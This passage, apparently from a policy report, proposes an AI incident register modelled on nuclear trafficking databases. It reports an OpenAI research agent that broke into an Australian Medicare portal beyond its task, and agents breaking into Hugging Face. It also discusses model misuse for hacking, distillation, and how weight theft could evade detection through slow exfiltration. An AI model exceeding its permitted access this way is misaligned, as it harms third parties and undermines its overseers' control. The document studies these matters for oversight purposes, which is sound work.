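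Theft of access means using the developer's own service without permission. It is the closest of the three to the theft of a density gauge, because the developer can end it by cancelling the login. In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release and had offered to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group got in on the day of the announcement, and that it still had access when Bloomberg published. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*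 adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

Nobody reported that the users had copied the weights, so an official should record the case as theft of access. The group number is less obvious, but the case belongs in Group II. The nuclear rules put unauthorized possession there until the reporting state says clearly what the holder intended, and a press report that the users meant no harm doesn't meet that requirement. The official can move the case to Group III if the investigation confirms the press report.

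Thieves also steal access in order to misuse it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions a hacktivist who attacked several victims using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone's account. If the report form had only one "type" field, one official could correctly record this case as theft and another as malicious use.

In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers, which the developer can't get back, without taking the weights or necessarily anyone's login. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September the company was accusing seven laboratories. According to Internazionale's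 *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives counts for three other companies: 23 million for Moonshot over the same three months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu in June and July.

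The campaign is a better unit for counting incidents than the account, and the number of exchanges is a better measure of a campaign's size. In February the three laboratories averaged about 670 exchanges per account, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 43,000. A register that ranked campaigns by the number of accounts would put February's far ahead of Alibaba's, even though Alibaba's involved nine times as many exchanges. Counting each account as an incident would also add 3,500 incidents to the year's total for Alibaba's campaign alone, instead of one.

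Suppose a developer had to file one report for each operator with more than a million unauthorized exchanges. All four summer campaigns would qualify, as would MiniMax's and Moonshot's earlier ones. DeepSeek's first campaign would not, although Anthropic thought it serious enough to publish. With a fixed number, two officials would at least agree on which campaigns must be reported, and the developer could still report smaller ones voluntarily.

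Including distillation in a government register is more controversial. Companies routinely distil their own models, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. It objects to covert, industrial-scale campaigns that break its terms and come from a country where it doesn't sell. It also argues that distilled models probably lack the original's safeguards, which would make the campaigns a public danger as well as a commercial loss. But Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the companies behind these campaigns and has cited the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China.

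Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The attributions have some support from the US government. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling models from several US developers. But the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own evidence.

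A report can separate what the developer saw from what it concluded. The developer can count exchanges and show that accounts acted together, but it usually has to infer that the answers were used to train another model, a practice called distillation. The form should therefore mark that part as suspected. Distillation should also have its own category and not count toward the theft total. Otherwise, a few commercial disputes could make it easy to miss the one case in which someone took the model's weights.

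### Two questions instead of one list

For misuse, Anthropic's headings are a possible starting point. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the seven harm areas in the September report: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, fraud and distillation. Distillation differs from the other six because it describes what someone took from the model rather than what they did with it.

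Officials would disagree less if the form asked about these separately. It would first ask what the person took without permission (weights, access, answers or nothing), and then what they used the model for. The cases so far, together with an espionage campaign that comes up again below, would look like this:

| Case | Taken | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Weights | Many uses, mostly unknown |
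| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | No known harm |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Access | Hacking |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Answers | Training a rival model (alleged) |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Nothing known | Hacking |

Whoever classifies the hacktivist's case no longer has to choose between two correct answers. An analyst can count every theft of access, or every hacking case, without counting any incident twice in the same column.

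The second question may still need more than one answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude without telling them, nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period, and trained on the replies. The Free Press Journal reports that sensitive material, including content from a Chinese police case-management system, ended up on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic describes the incident as an attack on itself, but it was therefore also a breach of Moonshot's customers' privacy, and the official should be able to tick both.

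### How serious an event must be

A register can accept reports at four points: a refused dangerous request, a sustained attempt, a near miss, or actual harm. The nuclear database accepts attempts, even failed ones. Copying this rule exactly would be a mistake, because stealing a radioactive gauge involves a crime such as breaking into a van, whereas anyone can type a dangerous question into a chatbot, whether out of malice, out of curiosity or for a novel.

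Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users, and one in 10,000 of them sends a request each week that the model refuses as dangerous. The other proportions in this table are also hypothetical. The last column assumes that each report takes an official an hour and a half, the NRC's estimate for a routine nuclear event, and that officials work 1,800 hours a year.

| Trigger for a report | Assumed frequency | Reports a year | Full-time officials |
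|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 50,000 a week | 2,600,000 | about 2,170 |
| Sustained attempt | 1 in 100 of the above | 26,000 | about 22 |
| Substantial help from the model | 1 in 10 of the above | 2,600 | about 2 |
| Confirmed harm | 1 in 50 of the above | 52 | less than 1 |

Even if refusals were a hundred times rarer, one company would send 26,000 reports a year, whereas the nuclear database received 236 reports worldwide in 2025.

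Automatic detection adds to the excess of reports. If 50,000 of the 500 million users are dangerous, and the developer's software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will flag 45,000 people correctly and about 500,000 by mistake. Eleven out of twelve reports will then concern someone innocent. A better detector would help, but with so few dangerous users, even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. The developer would also give the government about half a million innocent people's conversations every week.

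A rule that requires harm has the opposite fault. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident as an event in which harm has occurred, and note that the EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems also depends on harm rather than on a break-in. Under such a rule, a developer whose weights had just been stolen would have nothing to report until someone used them to cause harm, and by then the weights might be in several countries.

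The threshold should therefore differ between theft and misuse. Theft of weights should be reportable once there has been a break-in or a serious attempt at one, even if no one has been harmed. Such events are likely to be rare, and the first days matter most. Misuse could be reportable when it causes harm or when the model gives substantial help towards a serious crime. The guidance should include examples of "substantial help", because officials will otherwise disagree about what it means. One workable test is whether the person got something from the model that they could not easily have found with a search engine.

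Other developers could learn from a near miss, even though there is no theft to report. For example, a developer might find that every contractor had access to its weights for a month, but that its records show nobody copied them. The nuclear system might not count a comparable case as an incident either, because the material never left the owner's control. An AI register could accept near misses under a separate heading, so that they don't inflate the number of thefts.

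The nuclear system deals with minor events by letting states list them on a quarterly batch form, and an AI register could go one step further:

- An individual report for any theft or serious attempted theft of closed weights, theft of access to a restricted model, large distillation campaigns, and misuse above the threshold.
- A quarterly list for stolen logins to ordinary models and for small frauds.
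- A quarterly total, by category, for refused requests.

The totals would contain no conversations, and one person at the company could compile them. Officials could still see from them whether requests about poisons, for example, had tripled since the spring. The quarterly list needs an upper limit, though, like the one the IAEA's batch form sets on the strength of a radioactive source. For AI, the limit should be based on what the model can do, so a stolen login to a model capable of dangerous hacking should get its own report even if the thief used it only for homework.

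### What the form should ask

The first part of the nuclear form would need few changes. The "place" field would have to list three places, because the developer, perpetrator and victims may be in different countries. The "date" field should list two dates, when the activity began and when someone noticed it. The "material" field would list the model's name and version and whether its weights are public.

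Agents require much more. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the question and the answer may explain most of what happened. An agent may take hundreds of steps, consult websites, run programs and pass work to other agents before anything goes wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts on what an investigator would need to reconstruct such an event, and arrived at 17 items. They fall under three headings:

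| Heading | Examples of what to record |
|---|---|
| The agent and its path | Messages, reasoning, data it read or changed, how much freedom it had |
| Its abilities | Tools it could use and did use, whose permissions it acted under, who delegated the task |
| Its parts | Which other agents took part, and what they sent each other |

For several items on the list, a report should describe both how the system was designed to work and what happened in the incident. For example, a company may have designed an agent to ask a person before each purchase, but an employee may have switched that off. An investigator who reads only the design will look in the wrong place. Earlier work covered AI systems in general, or agents in non-security incidents. The new items were added for security reasons. For instance, a record of changes to an agent's memory can show that an attacker tampered with the memory.

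The 17 items are still a poor template for a report. They come from experts on compromised agents, which an attacker has turned against their owners, and much of the list is irrelevant when a fraudster opens an account. The items would also fill a report with trade secrets and personal data. One item is the authentication tokens that the agent used. A report should identify the login but omit the tokens, because a register of working tokens would itself be a target for thieves.

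Pustozerova and colleagues recognize the problem and distinguish the evidence a company retains from the information it discloses, but they don't settle which items should be compulsory. In practice, the company should preserve all 17 items and include only a few in the report. Officials can then ask for more if the case warrants it, provided the company keeps the records long enough. The paper notes that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker prepares slowly.

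The paper also recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. This protects privacy better than a free description, which can identify a company without naming it. But categories cover only what their designers thought of, and AI incidents change quickly. The nuclear form has both categories and a narrative, with the narrative in a part that the sender can restrict, and an AI form should do the same.

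### A worked example: the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly thirty organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified affected organizations.

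No AI register existed to receive a report. If one had, the form could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | | |
| Date noticed | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Date begun | First activity in the accounts | Anthropic, from its logs |
| Places | Developer: United States. Perpetrator: China (attributed). Victims: list of countries | Anthropic |
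| Taken from the developer | Nothing known | Anthropic |
| Used for | Hacking, for espionage | Anthropic |
| Model | Claude; weights not public | Anthropic |
| Group | I | The national office, on Anthropic's evidence |
| Status | Accounts closed; victims' networks unknown | Anthropic; victims for the rest |
| **Part 2** | | |
| Perpetrator | State-sponsored group, with the grounds for saying so | Anthropic |
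| Targets | Roughly thirty, a handful of them breached | Anthropic; victims to confirm |
| Share of the work that the model did | Summary of the logs | Anthropic |
| Information lost | Blank | Only the victims |
| Intruders still present? | Blank | Only the victims |
| Cost of the damage | Blank | Only the victims |

The incident fits fairly clearly in Group I, even though some organizations kept the intruders out, because the IAEA always puts malicious use there, including attempts. The attribution to China is the least certain entry on the form. If it turned out to be wrong and an ordinary criminal gang had run the campaign, the official would correct the perpetrator and the place but not the group.

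Anthropic could have filled in nearly all of Part 1 within days, during the investigation, but could never have completed Part 2. A developer can see that its model's output describes a successful break-in, but the output may be wrong, and only the victim can check which files were taken. The victim would see an intruder in its network but might not know that an AI model was involved.

If every target had filed its own report, the register could have received about thirty reports from victims and one from Anthropic. An official would need a way to tell that they all described one campaign. The label GTG-1002 could link them if Anthropic included it when notifying the victims and the form had a field for it.

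## Incidents that nobody sees or admits

Anthropic could have reported the GTG-1002 campaign because the company noticed it. A register receives a report only when someone notices an incident, recognizes what it is and passes it on, so the number of reports does not measure how many incidents occurred. In the nuclear field, police seizures and a second database compiled by outsiders give some idea of what the official register lacks.

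### Bomb material that its owner never reported missing

In May 1999 a border guard searched a car at a Danube crossing between Bulgaria and Romania. He found a receipt for "uranium 235" and, inside an air compressor in the boot, a lead container of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. French police seized a matching container in Paris in 2001, and Moldovan police seized a third in Chisinau in 2011. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, reports that American and French laboratories traced all three to one stockpile. US officials believe the Mayak plant in Russia produced the uranium.

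The three samples weighed about 15 grams together, but each seller claimed to have much more. Russia has not acknowledged losing any of it. An American laboratory paid a Russian institute $50,000 to analyze half a gram of the Bulgarian sample. The institute confirmed the measurements but said any state with suitable facilities could have made the uranium. The nuclear database lists the Bulgarian and French seizures because those two governments confirmed them. It therefore records where the uranium was seized, but not where or when someone took it.

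Other cases are missing from the database altogether. The same article reprints a list by Lyudmila Zaitseva, a researcher at the University of Salzburg, of 19 seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1992 and 2011. The list marks four of them, all in Russia, as not confirmed to the IAEA. Those four account for 11.5 of the 19.6 kilograms on the list, or nearly 60% of the material.

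Bunn's history of nuclear security, *Beyond Crises*, says that the evidence for the unconfirmed thefts includes confessions and convictions. He adds that the US government, in its classified records, treats a significant number of further cases as confirmed. The IAEA stopped updating its public list of confirmed cases involving bomb material after 2008, so outsiders can no longer check which ones are absent. Like Russia, the United States has gaps in its reporting. It usually discloses losses of civilian nuclear material but not of military material, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Plutonium is missing, but the government says nothing* (2018).

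Owners are also poor at noticing thefts. Stanev and Fetter write in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* that the United States has made or acquired 111,700 kilograms of plutonium and can account for 109,300. They think most or all of the 2,400-kilogram gap comes from bad measurements and unrecorded waste, and there is no evidence that anyone stole it. But a theft of five kilograms would change the gap by only about 0.2%.

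Most known cases were discovered when the thief looked for a buyer. *Nuclear and Radiological Security in a Global Context* (Jones, 2010) lists 21 interceptions between 1992 and 2003, nearly all resulting from police investigations rather than border detectors. In 1994 a metalworker at a Russian fuel plant carried out 1.7 kilograms of enriched uranium in a bag of apples. The security service arrested him in June 1995, after hearing that he was trying to sell the uranium. If he had stolen it for a buyer he already had, he might never have been noticed.

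### Two databases that disagree

The open-source database of the James Martin Center (CNS) covers much the same kinds of incident as the IAEA's register, but CNS researchers compile it from government publications and news reports in eleven languages. CNS took the IAEA figures in this table from the agency's publications at the time.

| Year | IAEA | CNS |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 167 |
| 2020 | 111 | 183 |
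| 2021 | 120 | 169 |

Meyer, Lengacher and Oh's *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* notes that the IAEA had 22 more incidents than CNS in 2019. Over the next two years the IAEA had 121 fewer, so the official totals left out at least 121 of the incidents that CNS found. Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* reports 150 incidents in the United States alone in 2021, more than the IAEA's total for the whole world that year.

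Secrecy can't explain that difference, since the American government published the incidents itself. Two more likely explanations are that CNS counts some events the IAEA doesn't, and that governments sent their reports late during the pandemic. The IAEA counts incidents by the year they were reported, so some of the missing ones may have appeared in later totals.

CNS also misses incidents outside the six countries that routinely publish theirs (Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States). For Russia it relies on the press, and found 50 incidents in nine years. Meyer then came across documents in which a Russian public health agency counted 209 cases of lost control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019. The Russian definition is broader and includes, for instance, travellers who set off radiation alarms at the border. The figures therefore aren't strictly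 comparable, but Meyer concludes that such incidents are about as frequent in Russia as in the United States.

A low number from a country that does publish can be just as hard to interpret. Belgium reported one to three incidents every year from 2013 to 2019, then none in 2020 or 2021. CNS wrote to the Belgian regulator to ask why and got no answer.

When CNS stopped updating its database in February 2023, the IAEA's totals lost an outside check. Though flawed, the CNS database had revealed a gap of 121 incidents in two years. An AI register would need a similar outside check from the start, with funding to keep it running.

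### What developers can see

In AI, the chance of detection depends mainly on where the model runs. If the developer runs it, every question and answer passes through the developer's software, which can store them. The developer can then search old conversations for a warning sign it has only just learned about. Nuclear authorities can't do anything similar, because they can't measure traffic that crossed a border post before it had a detector.

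However, a search finds only what someone thinks to look for. A user who splits a task among several accounts, or presents a break-in as a security exercise, may leave nothing that looks suspicious in any single conversation. The search is also limited to the period that the developer's records cover.

Some business customers don't want the developer to keep any of their data. The developer can still run an automatic check while the model is answering, but if the check misses something, the developer has nothing to search afterwards and can't correct the mistake.

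With an open-weight model or a stolen copy, the developer can't even run that first check. Misuse then comes to light only if a victim complains, the police find the model on a seized computer, or the user talks about it.

These differences can make a count of reports misleading. Suppose developers report 500 frauds one year and 300 the next. Their safeguards may have made some fraudsters give up, or the fraudsters may have moved to open-weight models, where no developer can see them. The police could help settle this by recording which models they find on seized computers. A growing share of open-weight models would suggest that fraudsters had moved.

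Developers could also report to the register what share of their traffic they can search. If a developer can search 60% of its traffic and finds 30 serious cases there, the simplest estimate for the whole service is 30 / 0.6, or 50. The true figure is probably higher, because people who want to avoid detection have a reason to use the part the developer can't search.

### How anyone would notice stolen weights

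A thief only copies the weights, so a developer that checked its files would find nothing missing. The developer has to detect the copying or wait for the copy to turn up somewhere.

A developer's best chance of catching someone copying a model is to notice the size of the transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours and would stand out if it went to an unfamiliar address. A patient thief could send ten gigabytes a day, which might pass for ordinary traffic, and finish in 200 days. If the developer deleted its network records after 90 days, it could never reconstruct the whole transfer.

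Records of who opened the weights file are of limited use, because a developer with many customers loads the weights onto its own machines all the time, and one more authorized login looks routine. A decoy is a better alarm. The developer can put a fake set of weights where a thief would look but no employee has reason to go, so almost any attempt to open it is worth investigating.

If the developer misses the copying, discovery of the theft depends on what the thief does next. A thief who posts the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA, reveals the theft at once. One who offers them for sale may run into an undercover police officer, as the uranium sellers in Chisinau did. If he runs a cheap chatbot service on the stolen model, the developer can ask it a few hundred unusual questions and compare the answers with its own model's. A close match is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove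 theft, because a rival's model distilled from the developer's could give similar answers.

A government that stole weights for its own intelligence service would have no reason to do any of these things. It could run the copy offline, and the developer might learn of the theft only from a defector or a friendly intelligence agency. A register will therefore mostly record thefts by people who were careless or wanted money, as the nuclear database does. If it listed no thefts by governments, that would be weak evidence that none had happened.

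### Eighty-three days in Australia

A case from 2026 shows how long discovery can take even when the developer has all the records. In June an OpenAI research team asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of some internal files and left a small test file behind. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

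An agent overstepping its limits is neither misuse nor theft, but this incident is useful here because emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament allow an unusually exact timeline. Most of the dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*; the last comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
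|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the country's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
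| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to send the email, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and other outlets repeated the figure. That count runs from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country's calendar. OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am Australian time, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco.

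Public anger centred on the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. But nearly two-thirds of the delay, 54 days, came before the discovery. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery would have brought the news to Australia 26 days earlier, but it would not have made OpenAI discover the incident any sooner.

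OpenAI found the case by going back over billions of test and training runs, which no nuclear regulator could do. This is a reason to keep records, but they don't guarantee quick detection. OpenAI owned the agent, had set the task and held the logs, and still took 54 days to find the case. Misuse by customers may take longer to find, because customers who misuse a model try to hide it. But developers may also watch their customers more closely than their own experiments, in which case they could find misuse sooner.

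The victim did not notice the breach, and the government's inquiry will also examine why its own systems missed it. OpenAI's message sat for a day and a half in a mailbox for public tip-offs, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three more Australian bodies whose systems the agent may have affected, so the number of incidents was uncertain when the news broke.

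Anyone who relied on OpenAI's own publications would have missed the case too. On 16 September the company published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, but left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for five weeks. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to OpenAI's rules, which set a slower process for cases that affect outsiders. An Australian official wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without his agency's agreement. In July OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

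A register should record the dates of access, discovery, notice and publication for every incident. After a few years, analysts could use the delays between these dates to estimate how many recent incidents are still undiscovered. For example, if half of all cases take more than 54 days to discover, the figures for the last two months of any year will be less than half complete when the year ends.

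### Estimating the incidents that two sources both miss

Late cases eventually reach the register, but others never do. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they take a second catch and check what share of it is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish.

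An AI register could treat reports from developers as the first catch and reports from victims and police as the second. Suppose that developers report 60 incidents in a year, that victims and police report 40, and that 12 incidents appear in both sets. Developers caught 12 of the 40 incidents that the others found, or 30%. If they also caught 30% of everything else, their 60 reports represent about 200 incidents:

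estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The register contains 88 incidents (60 + 40, minus the 12 counted twice). The other 112 of the estimated 200 are unseen, so coverage, the share of all incidents that reach the register, is 44%. Even if the method is sound, the estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. The standard error of the total is about 43, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere between 115 and 285.

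The larger danger is that both sources tend to catch the same cases. Suppose the true total is 200 incidents, 50 crude and 150 careful. The crude ones are easy for everyone to spot. For example, a fraudster who pastes the model's answers unedited into his emails may alert both the developer and his victims.

| | Crude | Careful | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Developers report | 45 | 15 | 60 |
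| Victims and police report | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Both report | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Estimate from the formula | 50 | 150 | 86 |

Each source sends as many reports as before, but 28 incidents now appear in both sets, so the estimated total falls to 86. The register contains 72 incidents, so its staff would conclude that they were missing 14, when they are actually missing 128.

If the staff can sort the reports into crude and careful incidents before they apply the formula, they get the right answer for each group. But the estimate of 150 careful incidents depends on a single match. With two matches it would be 75, and with none the formula gives no finite answer. Sorting also doesn't help count incidents that neither source could ever catch. Another 200 of those would leave every reported number in the table unchanged.

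The estimate can also be too large if a developer and a victim describe one campaign so differently that nobody connects their reports, because the overlap then looks too small. In the first example, missing six of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 400. A shared label such as GTG-1002 is therefore important for estimating coverage as well as for avoiding duplicates.

The method suits AI well because only one of its two sources has to be equally likely to catch every kind of incident. Developers can miss every incident involving an open-weight model, and the estimate will still be about right as long as victims and police notice those incidents as often as others. The register could test whether they do with a survey of fraud victims or a sample of seized computers.

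Stanev and Fetter applied a variant of the method to bomb material. They took 21 seizures between 1992 and 2015 and counted a second seizure from the same source as a recapture. Assuming one recapture, they estimated that there were about 105 items in all, with a standard error of about 70, and that the authorities had recovered 20% of them. They call the assumptions behind the method "highly questionable". If the three matching containers from Bulgaria, France and Moldova count as recaptures, there was more than one recapture, and the estimate should be lower.

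Police and customs officers seize an estimated 6–16% of heroin, 4–19% of poached African ivory and 24–43% of cocaine, and Stanev and Fetter thought it reasonable to expect a recovery rate in roughly the same range for bomb material. After allowing for large shipments that nobody has ever intercepted, they estimated that 90 to 250 kilograms were outside government control. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but it shows that the 20 kilograms in the seizure records may be a small part of the total.

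Only someone who can read the individual reports can match them. CNS couldn't calculate the IAEA's coverage because it couldn't see which of its own incidents the IAEA had also recorded. The IAEA could have calculated it using the CNS list. For AI, the secretariat or a trusted outside statistician would need access to both sets of reports, even if the public saw only the result. Other fields have estimated their coverage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the American regulator.

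### What counts from the news can show

The AI Incident Database grew by 76% in 18 months, from 547 incidents in September 2023 to 962 in March 2025. Editors add an incident when someone submits an article about it, so the total can rise without more incidents occurring if journalists write more about AI or a few contributors submit more articles. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active contributors are current or former editors of the database.

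Richards and her colleagues warn that this way of collecting cases heavily biases the statistics, making them unsuitable for calculating how common a type of incident is or whether it is increasing. The number of articles per incident, which ranges from one to 58, is also a poor guide to severity because it partly reflects how newsworthy the victim was.

The OECD's monitor searches the web for news reports and classifies them automatically, so it doesn't depend on volunteers' spare time, but it can only find incidents that journalists hear about and choose to print. A news search in July 2026 could not have found the Medicare breach, because only OpenAI might have known about it, and OpenAI didn't record it until August.

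Such collections are better at showing that something can happen and how people respond when it does. If one contains three cases of criminals cloning a relative's voice, a regulator knows that the crime exists and roughly how it works. Richards and her colleagues used the database to study who takes responsibility for the harm. Since the editors began tracking official responses in 2023, developers or the organizations using their systems have responded to only 5.8% of new incidents. Incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, seem to have prompted the strongest demands for new laws. The articles seldom contain enough technical detail to help other developers prevent similar incidents.

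A news-based collection is free and already exists, but using it as the second catch can make the estimate too low, because journalists learn about many AI incidents from the developers themselves. Suppose the developers report 60 incidents, 30 of which they have also announced publicly. The press covers those 30 and finds ten more on its own, three of which the developers also reported. The overlap is then 33, and the formula gives a total of about 73 instead of 200. If the staff leave the 30 announced incidents out of the press's list, ten remain with an overlap of three, and the estimate returns to 200. To do this, they would have to know how each journalist first heard of the incident, which they cannot learn from the article's headline or date.

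## Why companies report or stay silent

Some incidents are missing from a register because the developer knows about them but doesn't report them. A developer that has just found a break-in can estimate roughly what it would lose by reporting it and by staying silent. It may weigh these losses even where the law requires a report, since a regulator can only punish a failure to report if it discovers the incident.

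Reporting costs the developer an amount R, made up of lawyers' fees, staff time, lost customers and perhaps a lawsuit. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that the incident comes out anyway, through a victim, a journalist or an employee. The developer then loses an amount L, probably larger than R because people now know that it hid something, and may owe a penalty F for breaking a reporting law. On cost alone, it should report when:

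R < q(L + F)

Suppose that reporting costs $50 million, the chance of exposure is one in five, exposure costs $100 million, and the penalty is $1 million, the most California's law allows for one violation. Silence then costs an average of 0.2 × (100 + 1), or $20.2 million, less than half the cost of reporting. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the costs, the penalty, or the chance of exposure would have to change to make reporting cheaper.

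| What changes | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50m | $20.2m | Silence |
| A confidential channel cuts R to $5m | $5m | $20.2m | Reporting |
| The penalty rises to $600m | $50m | $140m | Reporting |
| The chance of exposure rises to one in two | $50m | $50.5m | Reporting, just |

Any penalty above $150 million would make reporting cheaper than staying silent. That is still 150 times the original fine, so a legislature that relies on fines alone needs very large ones as long as exposure is unlikely.

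The formula doesn't account for the directors who will report because they think it is right, or for the harm to people outside the company. It also treats q as fixed, although q depends on how many employees know about the incident and whether any of them would talk.

Repeated dealings with a regulator also affect whether a developer gains by reporting. Suppose a developer hides five incidents, each with a one-in-five chance of coming out, and that exposure of any one leads investigators to the rest. The chance that all five stay secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Exposure would cost $101 million per incident, or $505 million in total, so the expected cost of silence is about $340 million, compared with $250 million for reporting all five. On these figures, reporting is cheaper than silence only when there are four or more incidents. But a developer that decides case by case may already have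 hidden three when the fourth occurs, and reporting the fourth could expose the others.

### What OpenAI told its staff in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting that April. They also told the board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

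The New York Times, citing two anonymous sources, revealed the theft in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. Its article, which appears in full in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), gives two reasons the executives kept the theft from the public. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not consider the theft a national security matter, because they thought the hacker was acting alone, without links to any foreign state.

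The FBI might have been able to check that belief, but nobody had asked it to. An official using the nuclear database's groups would have put the case in Group II, for unknown intent, until someone established the motive. The incident might also count as theft, even though no weights were taken, because details of a model's design can help a rival reproduce it.

No AI law required a report at the time, so F was zero. But the executives raised q when they told the whole staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed safety projects at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and he later alluded to the breach on a podcast before the newspaper reported it. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information but that its real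 motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

### How often organizations hide a breach

For seven months, the FBI had access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang that locked its victims' files and demanded money to unlock them. This gave the bureau an unusually good measure of how many victims stayed silent. Its director estimated that only 20% had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

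Most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, so fear of a falling share price can't fully explain why victims stayed silent. Reporting could have helped them a lot. The FBI had stolen the gang's decryption keys and gave them to hundreds of victims, which saved them more than $130 million in ransoms (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*). But the operation was secret, so a victim deciding whether to call the FBI could not have known that it could help. An AI register should tell developers in advance what help they can expect.

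Listed companies also seem to withhold information about cyber-attacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered, and concluded that the evidence is consistent with under-reporting. In the month the attack was discovered, share values fell by about 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones.

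If these falls stood for L and R, and there was no penalty, a company would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below about 19% (0.7 / 3.6). This is a rough guide at best, because investors may have been punishing the concealment, or companies may have hidden the worst attacks, which would have cost them more even if disclosed. The sample also excludes attacks that are still secret, which have caused no such fall.

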